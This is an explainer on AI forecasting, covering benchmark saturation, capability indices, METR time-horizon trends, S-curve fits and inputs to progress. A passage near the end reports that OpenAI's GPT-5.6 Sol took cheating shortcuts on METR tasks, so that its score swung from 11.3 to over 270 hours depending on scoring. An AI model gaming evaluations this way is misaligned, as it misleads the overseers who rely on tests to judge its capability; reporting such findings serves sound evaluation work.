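# Will rapid AI progress continue? Forecasts, benchmark saturation and planning under uncertainty

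## What is being forecast, and what a saturated benchmark shows

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and how that will affect the economy and the power of states. Forecasters draw on test scores, trends in those scores, models of the money and computing power behind them, observation of AI at work, and expert judgement. Governments care about these forecasts because AI has recently improved faster than they can change much of what they build, from power grids to armies.

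Planners have to decide how far to count on AI progress continuing at its recent pace. This affects small decisions, such as when to review a regulation, and the largest one, the choice of a grand strategy. A grand strategy is a state's overall theory of how to use its military, economic and diplomatic means to keep itself secure. Alliances and industries can take decades to build, so any grand strategy a government adopts now depends on a guess about AI, even if the guess is unstated.

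### Four meanings of "progress will continue"

People who argue about whether progress will continue usually mean one of four claims, and they often switch between them. The percentages below are invented. They show one set of beliefs that a sensible person could hold about the period to the end of 2029.

1. New benchmarks will keep saturating: AI systems will reach the top of most of the tests that researchers publish in 2027. (95%)
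2. Measured capability will keep rising at least as fast as it has recently, on a scale that everyone agrees on beforehand. (60%)
3. The rate itself will rise, to at least double its recent value. (25%)
4. The effects of AI on the economy and on the balance of power between states will be larger than they are today. (90%)

The third probability cannot exceed the second, because if the rate doubles, capability has also risen at least as fast as before. This is the only logical constraint on these numbers. The first claim can hold while the second fails, because slower progress still reaches the top of a test, only later. The fourth could come true even if capability stopped rising tomorrow, since firms and armies would go on adopting existing systems. It could also fail during fast technical progress if cost, law or distrust kept the new systems out of use. Two people with identical views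 can therefore give 95% and 25% for "continued progress" if they mean different claims by it.

Public debate tends to start from the first claim because test results are the most visible evidence, but planners mostly need the other three.

### Why scores flatten while ability grows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which of them is better. On a chart, saturation can look like the end of progress, mostly because scores cannot rise above the maximum.

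A common way to model a test score, and the one that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build on, is an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. In this example, ability starts three units below the test's difficulty and rises by two units a year.

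| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 2 | +1 | 73% | 46 |
| 3 | +3 | 95% | 22 |
| 4 | +5 | 99.3% | 4 |
| 5 | +7 | 99.9% | 0.6 |

Ability grew by the same amount each year, but someone who watched only the score would report a breakthrough in year 2 and a stall by year 5, when the year's gain comes to about three questions on a test of 500. The score can also hide an acceleration. If ability had grown by four units in year 4 instead of two, the score would have reached 99.9% rather than 99.3%, and hardly anyone would have noticed that the rate of progress had doubled. A flat line at the top of a benchmark is therefore not evidence for or against the second or third claim.

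How quickly scores on a test pass through the steep part depends on how varied its tasks are. Ho and colleagues multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which is higher when the tasks are closer in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard (a slope of 2), moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above raises the score from 12% to 88%. If they range widely (a slope of 0.5), the same gain in ability raises it only from 38% to 62%. Ho and colleagues say that benchmarks often saturate within months because most cover a limited range of difficulty and AI systems improve quickly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar assumption about single questions, which is hard to dispute. It assumes that a question separates the best systems only when its difficulty is near their ability, since otherwise they all get it right or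 all get it wrong.

The curve also shows that the first and second claims need not both be true. Going from 5% to 95% takes six units of ability, which is three years at two units a year and six years at one. If progress slows to half the pace, the test still saturates but takes twice as long to do so.

How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how far beyond current AI systems its designers aim, not only on how fast those systems improve. On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks and tracks AI trends, the host said that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team there, gave GPQA as a success. Experts wrote and cross-checked its hard science questions in late 2023, and it lasted about two years. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski meant MirrorCode, which asks an AI system to rebuild an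 existing program without seeing its source code, to be very hard, but systems had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Both cases are consistent with rapid progress.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

The fullest count is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, drawn largely from reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and analyses 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

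Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test appears to allow. When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of system may still score differently. Reaching human level does not count as saturation, because systems can pass it and still differ from one another.

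Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that size. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. They class an index of 0.7 or more as high, and by that standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five questions, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top five systems were 11.4 points apart when the researchers took their snapshot, which gives an index of 0.22.

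The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. The index captures only the first part of the definition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, gets 0.99 although its top systems score only about 79%, which the researchers themselves regard as stagnation. The second reason is that they count a test of n questions as if it had only the square root of n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. The 500 questions of MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. With all 500 counted, its index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, although the five-question gap is still within chance by the usual 95% standard. In the researchers' own check, using the full count left only 18% of benchmarks in the same one of five bands but barely changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore solid, but the share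 of benchmarks called saturated depends on where the cutoff is set.

Older benchmarks are saturated somewhat more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those less than two. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but in a regression on all the properties together, age and test size have the most consistent effects. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because more questions shrink the standard error in the saturation formula, but a longer test can also resolve smaller differences in practice. Benchmarks that experts wrote are also less saturated than others of similar age, and BIG-Bench Hard and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI are among those not yet saturated. The crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older on average, which makes it harder to compare them with the expert-written ones.

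Surprisingly, keeping the test data hidden made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent it, and plausibly suggest that developers optimise against a familiar kind of task even when they have never seen the exact questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is enough to show that a hidden test can saturate but far too few to rule out that hiding it helps. Multiple-choice format and English-only content also made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the benchmarks' age.

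In a slide summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that regulators who write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules often cannot revise it as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

Flat benchmark scores have been a poor guide to AI progress before. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported minimal improvement over the previous year on most of some 50 benchmarks. The best image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had gained 0.1 percentage point. Parli concluded, correctly, that the field needed better tests, and AI systems kept improving. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on the hardest subset of GPQA when that benchmark appeared in November 2023, and the best system had reached 87.7% by the time of Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot.

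### What a near-perfect score leaves open

Saturation of a sound benchmark is good evidence of a minimum level of capability, since systems that answer nearly every question can do tasks of that kind. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that systems saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. A series of increasingly hard tests, each saturated in turn, shows that ability has risen a long way, but measuring how fast it has risen requires a common scale across tests, such as a capability index or a time horizon (the length of task that a system can complete).

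Some tests contain errors, though, and these distort results most near the top of the scale. On the S-shaped curve, the step from 98% to 99% represents as much ability as the step from 50% to 67%. If one answer in fifty in the official key is wrong, a perfect system scores about 98%, and a system can score higher only by matching the key's errors. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark makers freeze their answer keys at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. They used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to build a detector for suspicious keys, and 95% of its top 200 hits were real labelling errors. Corrections can also be wrong. *MMLU-Redux* is a subset of a popular knowledge test that 14 experts re-marked by hand. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares 100 of its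 mathematics questions with a second re-marking and reports one disagreement, where an expert had marked a correct solution wrong.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect, raising scores without improving the skill being tested. AI companies train their models on vast amounts of web text, which can include published tests. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Training a model on thousands of problems similar to those in a test is a milder form of the same problem, because the model gains a real skill, but perhaps a narrow one. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, had both faulty checks and leaked material. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that some checks rejected working solutions, while scores increasingly reflected whether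 a model had seen the projects in training.

Average scores also leave out how consistently a model answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so by most standards the test is saturated. Their average fell to 85.8% when success required answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 6.6 points apart on single tries but 29.4 points apart on this stricter measure.

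Some of that drop is inevitable. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time. The real models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. The researchers also chose seed questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the error rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The experiment does show that changing the scoring rule can make a seemingly saturated benchmark useful again. The stricter rule is the relevant one for a planner who wants to know whether a system can run unsupervised.

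### Differences that survive in the transcripts

A score also doesn't show how the system got its answer, which the transcript records. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tests whether transcripts can still distinguish systems after their scores have converged.

The study simulated saturation retrospectively. For each half-year, it used the models from the preceding half-year as a reference group. The questions that the three best of these had all answered correctly formed the "saturated" set. The task was to predict how well each newer model would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of its correct answers to saturated questions. The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and compares the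 capabilities of the models that produced them. Across 16 models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. Simpler signals, such as the length and style of the text, did not reliably beat the baseline.

The 5.3 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, which amounts to predicting no progress, and extending the recent trend would probably have beaten it too. The gain was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in mathematics and science.

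Running the method on earlier periods exposed a worse problem. The first reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated them in mathematics, with an error of 6.20 against 0.24 for ordinary models of the same months. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts cut the error only to 3.37. The method can therefore keep an old benchmark useful while new systems resemble old ones, but it failed at the kind of break in the trend that a planner would most want to detect.

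### Terms for reading a forecast

Most forecasts of AI progress come as a median, an interval or a conditional probability, and each is easy to misread.

A forecaster's median date for an event is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2032 is compatible with a 15% chance that the event happens by 2028 and a 20% chance that it still hasn't happened by 2060. The chances of earlier and later dates matter most for insurance, and they are lost when the median is read as a prediction that the event will happen in 2032.

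An interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. But an interval may cover only some of the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best systems gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval covers uncertainty about the past slope. It doesn't include the chance, which they acknowledge, that whatever drove the trend will change, so an interval for a future year has to be wider than the slope alone implies.

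A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that spending on AI computing keeps growing until 2030, an 80% chance that the recent pace of progress lasts if it does, and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall probability that the pace lasts is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. A second forecaster who accepts both conditional figures but sees a 90% chance of continued spending growth arrives at 74%. They disagree only about spending, but a planner who sees only the totals cannot tell. The conditional figures are also useful to governments, which can sometimes change the condition, for instance by restricting chip exports.

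## Extending past trends in measured capability

Single benchmarks saturate, so forecasters extend trends in either a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, or time horizons, which have no maximum. On both measures, capability has risen steadily for years, and faster since 2024. The size of the speedup is less certain because estimates depend on which tasks are in the test and where the fitted line begins.

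### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Two AI systems can be compared even if they have only one test in common. Suppose that scores follow the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. System A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a medium one, while system B scores 60% on the medium test and 10% on a hard one. Their scores on the medium test put B 1.8 units above A in ability. A's scores also show that the medium test is 3.6 units harder than the easy one, and B's show that the hard test is 2.6 units harder than the medium one. The hard test is therefore 6.2 units harder than the easy one, although neither system took both.

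Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores and excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the scores with the smallest squared error. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fix both by giving WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

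The program does not use release dates or computing power, yet the abilities it estimates for the best systems fall close to a straight line over time. This is the main reason to take the trend of 0.55 units a year seriously. A year's progress at that rate about equals the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Few people have any feeling for what a unit means, so Ho and colleagues also convert abilities into time horizons. The best fit is

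horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

which explains 85% of the variation in the (logged) horizons. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, and it turns 0.55 units a year into a doubling roughly every four months.

Extending the line for three years from late 2025 gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17-week estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks counted round the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, and an error of 0.1 in the ability changes the result by about 45%. The formula is also based on systems with horizons of a few hours at most, so nobody has checked that it holds for tasks that take months.

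Ho and colleagues call the projection naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. They estimate that if the computing power used for training stopped growing, progress would slow but continue, with better methods alone adding about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5). They also tested the method on past data and found that a line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then.

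Ho and colleagues also caution that their index is a single number, so two systems with the same value can be good at different things. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their index value predicts and worse on one that uses images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate because almost every system scores near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overstates it.

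### Has the index sped up?

Ho and colleagues let the line change slope once and found that the fit improved most with the change in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

On its own, the bend is weak evidence of acceleration, because the same search found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The bend is more believable because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar change in the same year with different tasks. The choice of slope also matters a great deal, since using 0.689 units per year instead of 0.55 adds 0.42 units over three years, which multiplies the projected horizon by almost five.

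More recent evidence points to a further speed-up, at least at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale that Epoch AI keeps up to date. If the estimate is right, this speed-up is in addition to the one in April 2024. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index when Hong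 (2026) tested both in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Timing tasks with people

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Each task is rated by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time the system takes. An AI system usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

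For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours is 4 hours, so one slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. These professionals are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

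Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It is the same S-shaped curve as for benchmark scores, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The 80% horizon follows from the other two numbers:

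80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures imply, its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. One report may therefore say the system can do a day and a half of work while another says an hour, depending on the success rate each uses.

The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task will therefore often not help. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but with horizons of very different lengths, so a horizon measured on code can't be applied to law or biology.

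### How fast the horizon doubles

To get a trend, METR takes the systems that were the best at their release and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, or 210 days in round numbers. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks and recalculated:

| Systems released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
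|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older systems not retested) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days are all fair summaries of METR's data, but they lead to very different forecasts. In a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 if it doubled every 196 days, 6.9 if every 131 days, and 17 if every 89 days.

The doubling time shortens down both columns, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks. But the later windows contain few systems. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

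Much of the difference between the columns comes from the change of test. The revision added 73 tasks and removed 15, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both sets of tasks. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the drop from 165 to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and it may well be right, but it would have reported faster progress even if no new system had appeared.

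METR's straight line also depends on the assumption that equal multiples of task length are equally hard, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used data on 26 systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises about as METR assumes. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

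This casts doubt on some of the apparent speed-up, because the best systems crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, but it can't explain the growth that followed. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes that August, a doubling about every 89 days. Both horizons are beyond the easy stretch. Two systems with wide error bars are not enough to establish a trend, but fast growth clearly continued where the tasks do get harder.

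METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the result as a horizon of about a working week for recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two recent figures in the table's last column.

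### What the doubling time does to a projection

Suppose that the best AI system in April 2026 could do three-hour tasks with 80% success. December 2027 is 20 months, or about 609 days, later. The projected horizon is

3 hours × 2^(609 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2027 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 2.9 | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 4.6 | 75 hours |
| 120 days | 5.1 | about 100 hours |
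| 89 days | 6.8 | about 340 hours |

Projecting at the long-run rate gives a system that reliably does just under three days' work, while projecting with a four-month doubling time gives one that does two and a half weeks' work. This example is not a forecast, but it shows how sensitive such projections are to the assumed doubling time.

For planning, asking when the horizon will reach a given length is often more useful than asking how long it will be on a given date. From the same starting point, the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours in August 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in February 2028 if it doubles every 120 and in August 2029 if it doubles every 210. A government can plan around a range of about two years, but would struggle to plan around the fifteenfold range in hours, from 22 to 340, that these trends give for a single date. The starting value matters less than the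 doubling time. If the true horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours rather than 3, every date is one doubling time later, which is three months on the fastest of these trends and seven on the slowest.

### The case for a plateau

A straight line on METR's chart doesn't prove that growth is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data on 15 frontier models released up to November 2025, and their curves level off. They present this leveling off as a plausible alternative that forecasters had dismissed too quickly, not as their own forecast.

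An S-curve for the horizon has the form

horizon = L / (1 + exp(−k × (time − turning point)))

where L is the ceiling and k sets the speed. At the turning point the horizon has reached half of L, and from then on it gains fewer hours each year. Long before that, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential L × exp(k × (time − turning point)). In fact the S-curve always equals that exponential multiplied by one minus the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 10% it is 10% lower. At the turning point it is half as high, which is a lag of just one doubling. METR's intervals for recent systems often span a factor of two in each direction, so an S-curve could get all the way to its turning point before any single measurement distinguished it from an exponential.

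Ge and colleagues also propose a reason growth should slow. They treat capability as the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve. One is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and built larger models. The other is training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They prove that when such curves start to level off one after another, their product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, and then flattens. On this view, METR's straight-line trend comes from a series of separate inventions, and extending it assumes that the next invention will arrive soon enough to sustain it. This argument is the strongest part of the paper, because reasoning was a large advance and nobody can guarantee another of the same size.

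Their fit puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. They also fitted one plain S-curve to all the data, and its turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The plain curve has a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured error in raw task length, so missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts far more than missing a four-minute horizon by half. METR fits the logarithm of task length, so the same percentage error counts equally for short and long horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

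Later measurements have contradicted both curves. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. METR's estimates for systems released around June 2025 ranged from 94 minutes (o3, in April) to 138 minutes (GPT-5, in August), which implies a ceiling of about three to five hours for the plain curve. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

The curve with two technologies held up for longer. Extending METR's seven-month trend from the last system in the data gives a horizon of about six hours in early July 2026. The reasoning part can at most double after its turning point, so the plateau should come at around 12 hours. A plateau there looked possible that summer, because METR's most conservative estimate for OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, no higher than Opus 4.6's result in February. By November the reported horizon was about 40 hours and still doubling every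 few months. METR had changed its tasks again in between, so this is not a clean test. But 40 hours is more than three times the predicted plateau, and the January revision didn't change any system's estimate by that much.

The seven-month exponential also badly underestimated progress. It implied a horizon of under four hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was at about 12. Ge and colleagues' broader point still stands, since an S-curve that turns in 2028 would fit today's data as well as an exponential does. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves, which is that with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements greatly change the estimated ceiling.

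### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Estimates near that edge can depend heavily on which tasks are included. In a March analysis, METR (2026), Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to about seven when tasks whose text is public are left out. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the drop more likely reflects the large effect of a few machine-learning tasks on which this model is very good. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are also imprecise. About 80% are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest tasks on any such list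 are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best systems' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

The oddest result concerns easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better record produced a lower score. This happens because METR's curve has only one slope to fit both ends. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve, and the flatter curve then runs on further into long tasks, where there is little data to hold it down. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would hope.)

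Most of these errors look smaller once converted into dates. Cutting a horizon by 40% sets it back by three quarters of a doubling, or about three months if the horizon doubles every four months. Errors that are the same for every system don't affect the doubling time. Errors that grow as systems approach the test's upper limit are more damaging because they distort the trend.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large such an error can get. METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how it scored attempts it had classified as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported that counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270. If time horizons double every four months, those two numbers are about a year and a half apart. The lower figure is closer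 to what most people mean by completing a task, but it probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it hadn't found a shortcut.

### How much independent evidence there is

Forecasters who distrust trends over time can try to tie capability to something more basic, such as the computing power used in training. Costa set out to do this, found that the public record doesn't allow it, and wrote an audit explaining why. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. The gap can't be treated as random, because it is widest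 for the newest and most capable systems.

Of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's audit, 52 are METR horizons, so an error in METR's tasks would affect nearly three quarters of the record. That share probably overstates the problem, because 52 is the number one would get by counting a 50% and an 80% horizon separately for each of the 26 systems METR measured, and Costa selected the systems rather than sampling them. Ho and colleagues' index provides a partly separate check, since it uses dozens of other benchmarks and its trend bends in the same year. Still, both the index and METR's horizons rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can mark.

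Costa recommends that anyone who revises a benchmark run a planned group of older systems on both versions. At the current level of noise, detecting a 10% change in METR's scale would take about 31 shared systems, but only seven exist. Running these systems would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and would show how much of the next measured acceleration comes from the change in the test.

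### Whether benchmarks can still set an upper limit

A saturated benchmark sets a lower limit on what a system can do but almost no upper limit, because only failures show that an ability is missing. By the end of 2025, METR's intervals were lopsided in this way. On the original tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The estimate is about 2.6 times the lower end, while the upper end is about 4.4 times the estimate.

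This matters to any government that uses tests to decide when a system is too weak to be dangerous. Longer tasks restore the upper limit for a while, as METR's did in November 2026, but each doubling in task length requires more expert time. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total. If the length of task that the best systems can complete doubles every four months, that task becomes too short to test them within months. Keeping ahead for a year would require a task eight times as long, which would take each expert two months.

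Tests of judgement are more promising as an upper limit, because AI systems still fail them. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the extrapolated horizons are also far longer than the real research tasks that AI completes. The claim that benchmarks can no longer set an upper limit is therefore too strong in general, but close to true for the automatically checked tasks on which both trends mostly rest. Tests of judgement need human graders, and so far few such tests exist, with no long record from which to fit a trend.

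## Models of what drives progress and what could slow it

Fitting a trend doesn't show what caused it. Time horizons would have followed the same line whether the growth came mostly from spending, which companies can't multiply forever, or from better methods, which researchers might keep finding. Models of the causes are meant to separate the two. They differ most in how they treat AI doing AI research, which barely mattered until recently.

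### What goes into a better AI system

Companies have improved AI systems in five main ways. They train each model with more compute, meaning more calculations. They find better algorithms, which reach the same ability with fewer calculations. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. They let models use more compute while answering, so they can reason for longer or try several approaches. And they write agent software, which gives a model tools, notes and a way to work through a task in many steps.

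*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of how fast these inputs have grown, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some rougher ones.

| Input | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4 to 5 times, since 2010 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, initial training only | about 3 times |
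| Efficiency of algorithms, all stages of training | 3.5 or 10 times, depending on the estimate |
| Efficiency gained after initial training, for example from agent software | about 3 times (Anthropic's informal estimate) |
| Compute available for running models | about 2.5 times |
| Cost of running a model of given ability | falls to about a tenth |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times |

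Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown more than tenfold a year. The rows overlap, so multiplying all of them would count some gains twice. Reinforcement learning has no row because companies publish very little about how its benefits grow with scale.

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A chip shortage would therefore slow both the search for better algorithms and the training of bigger models. Some algorithms also seem to help only in large models. By one estimate, the efficiency of initial training improves by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If so, better algorithms are a weaker substitute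 for compute than the table suggests.

### Chips, electricity, money and data

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold from their early 2025 size before hitting limits on power and other inputs. If they grow 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that size in about 2031. But the industry as a whole could run short of these inputs sooner.

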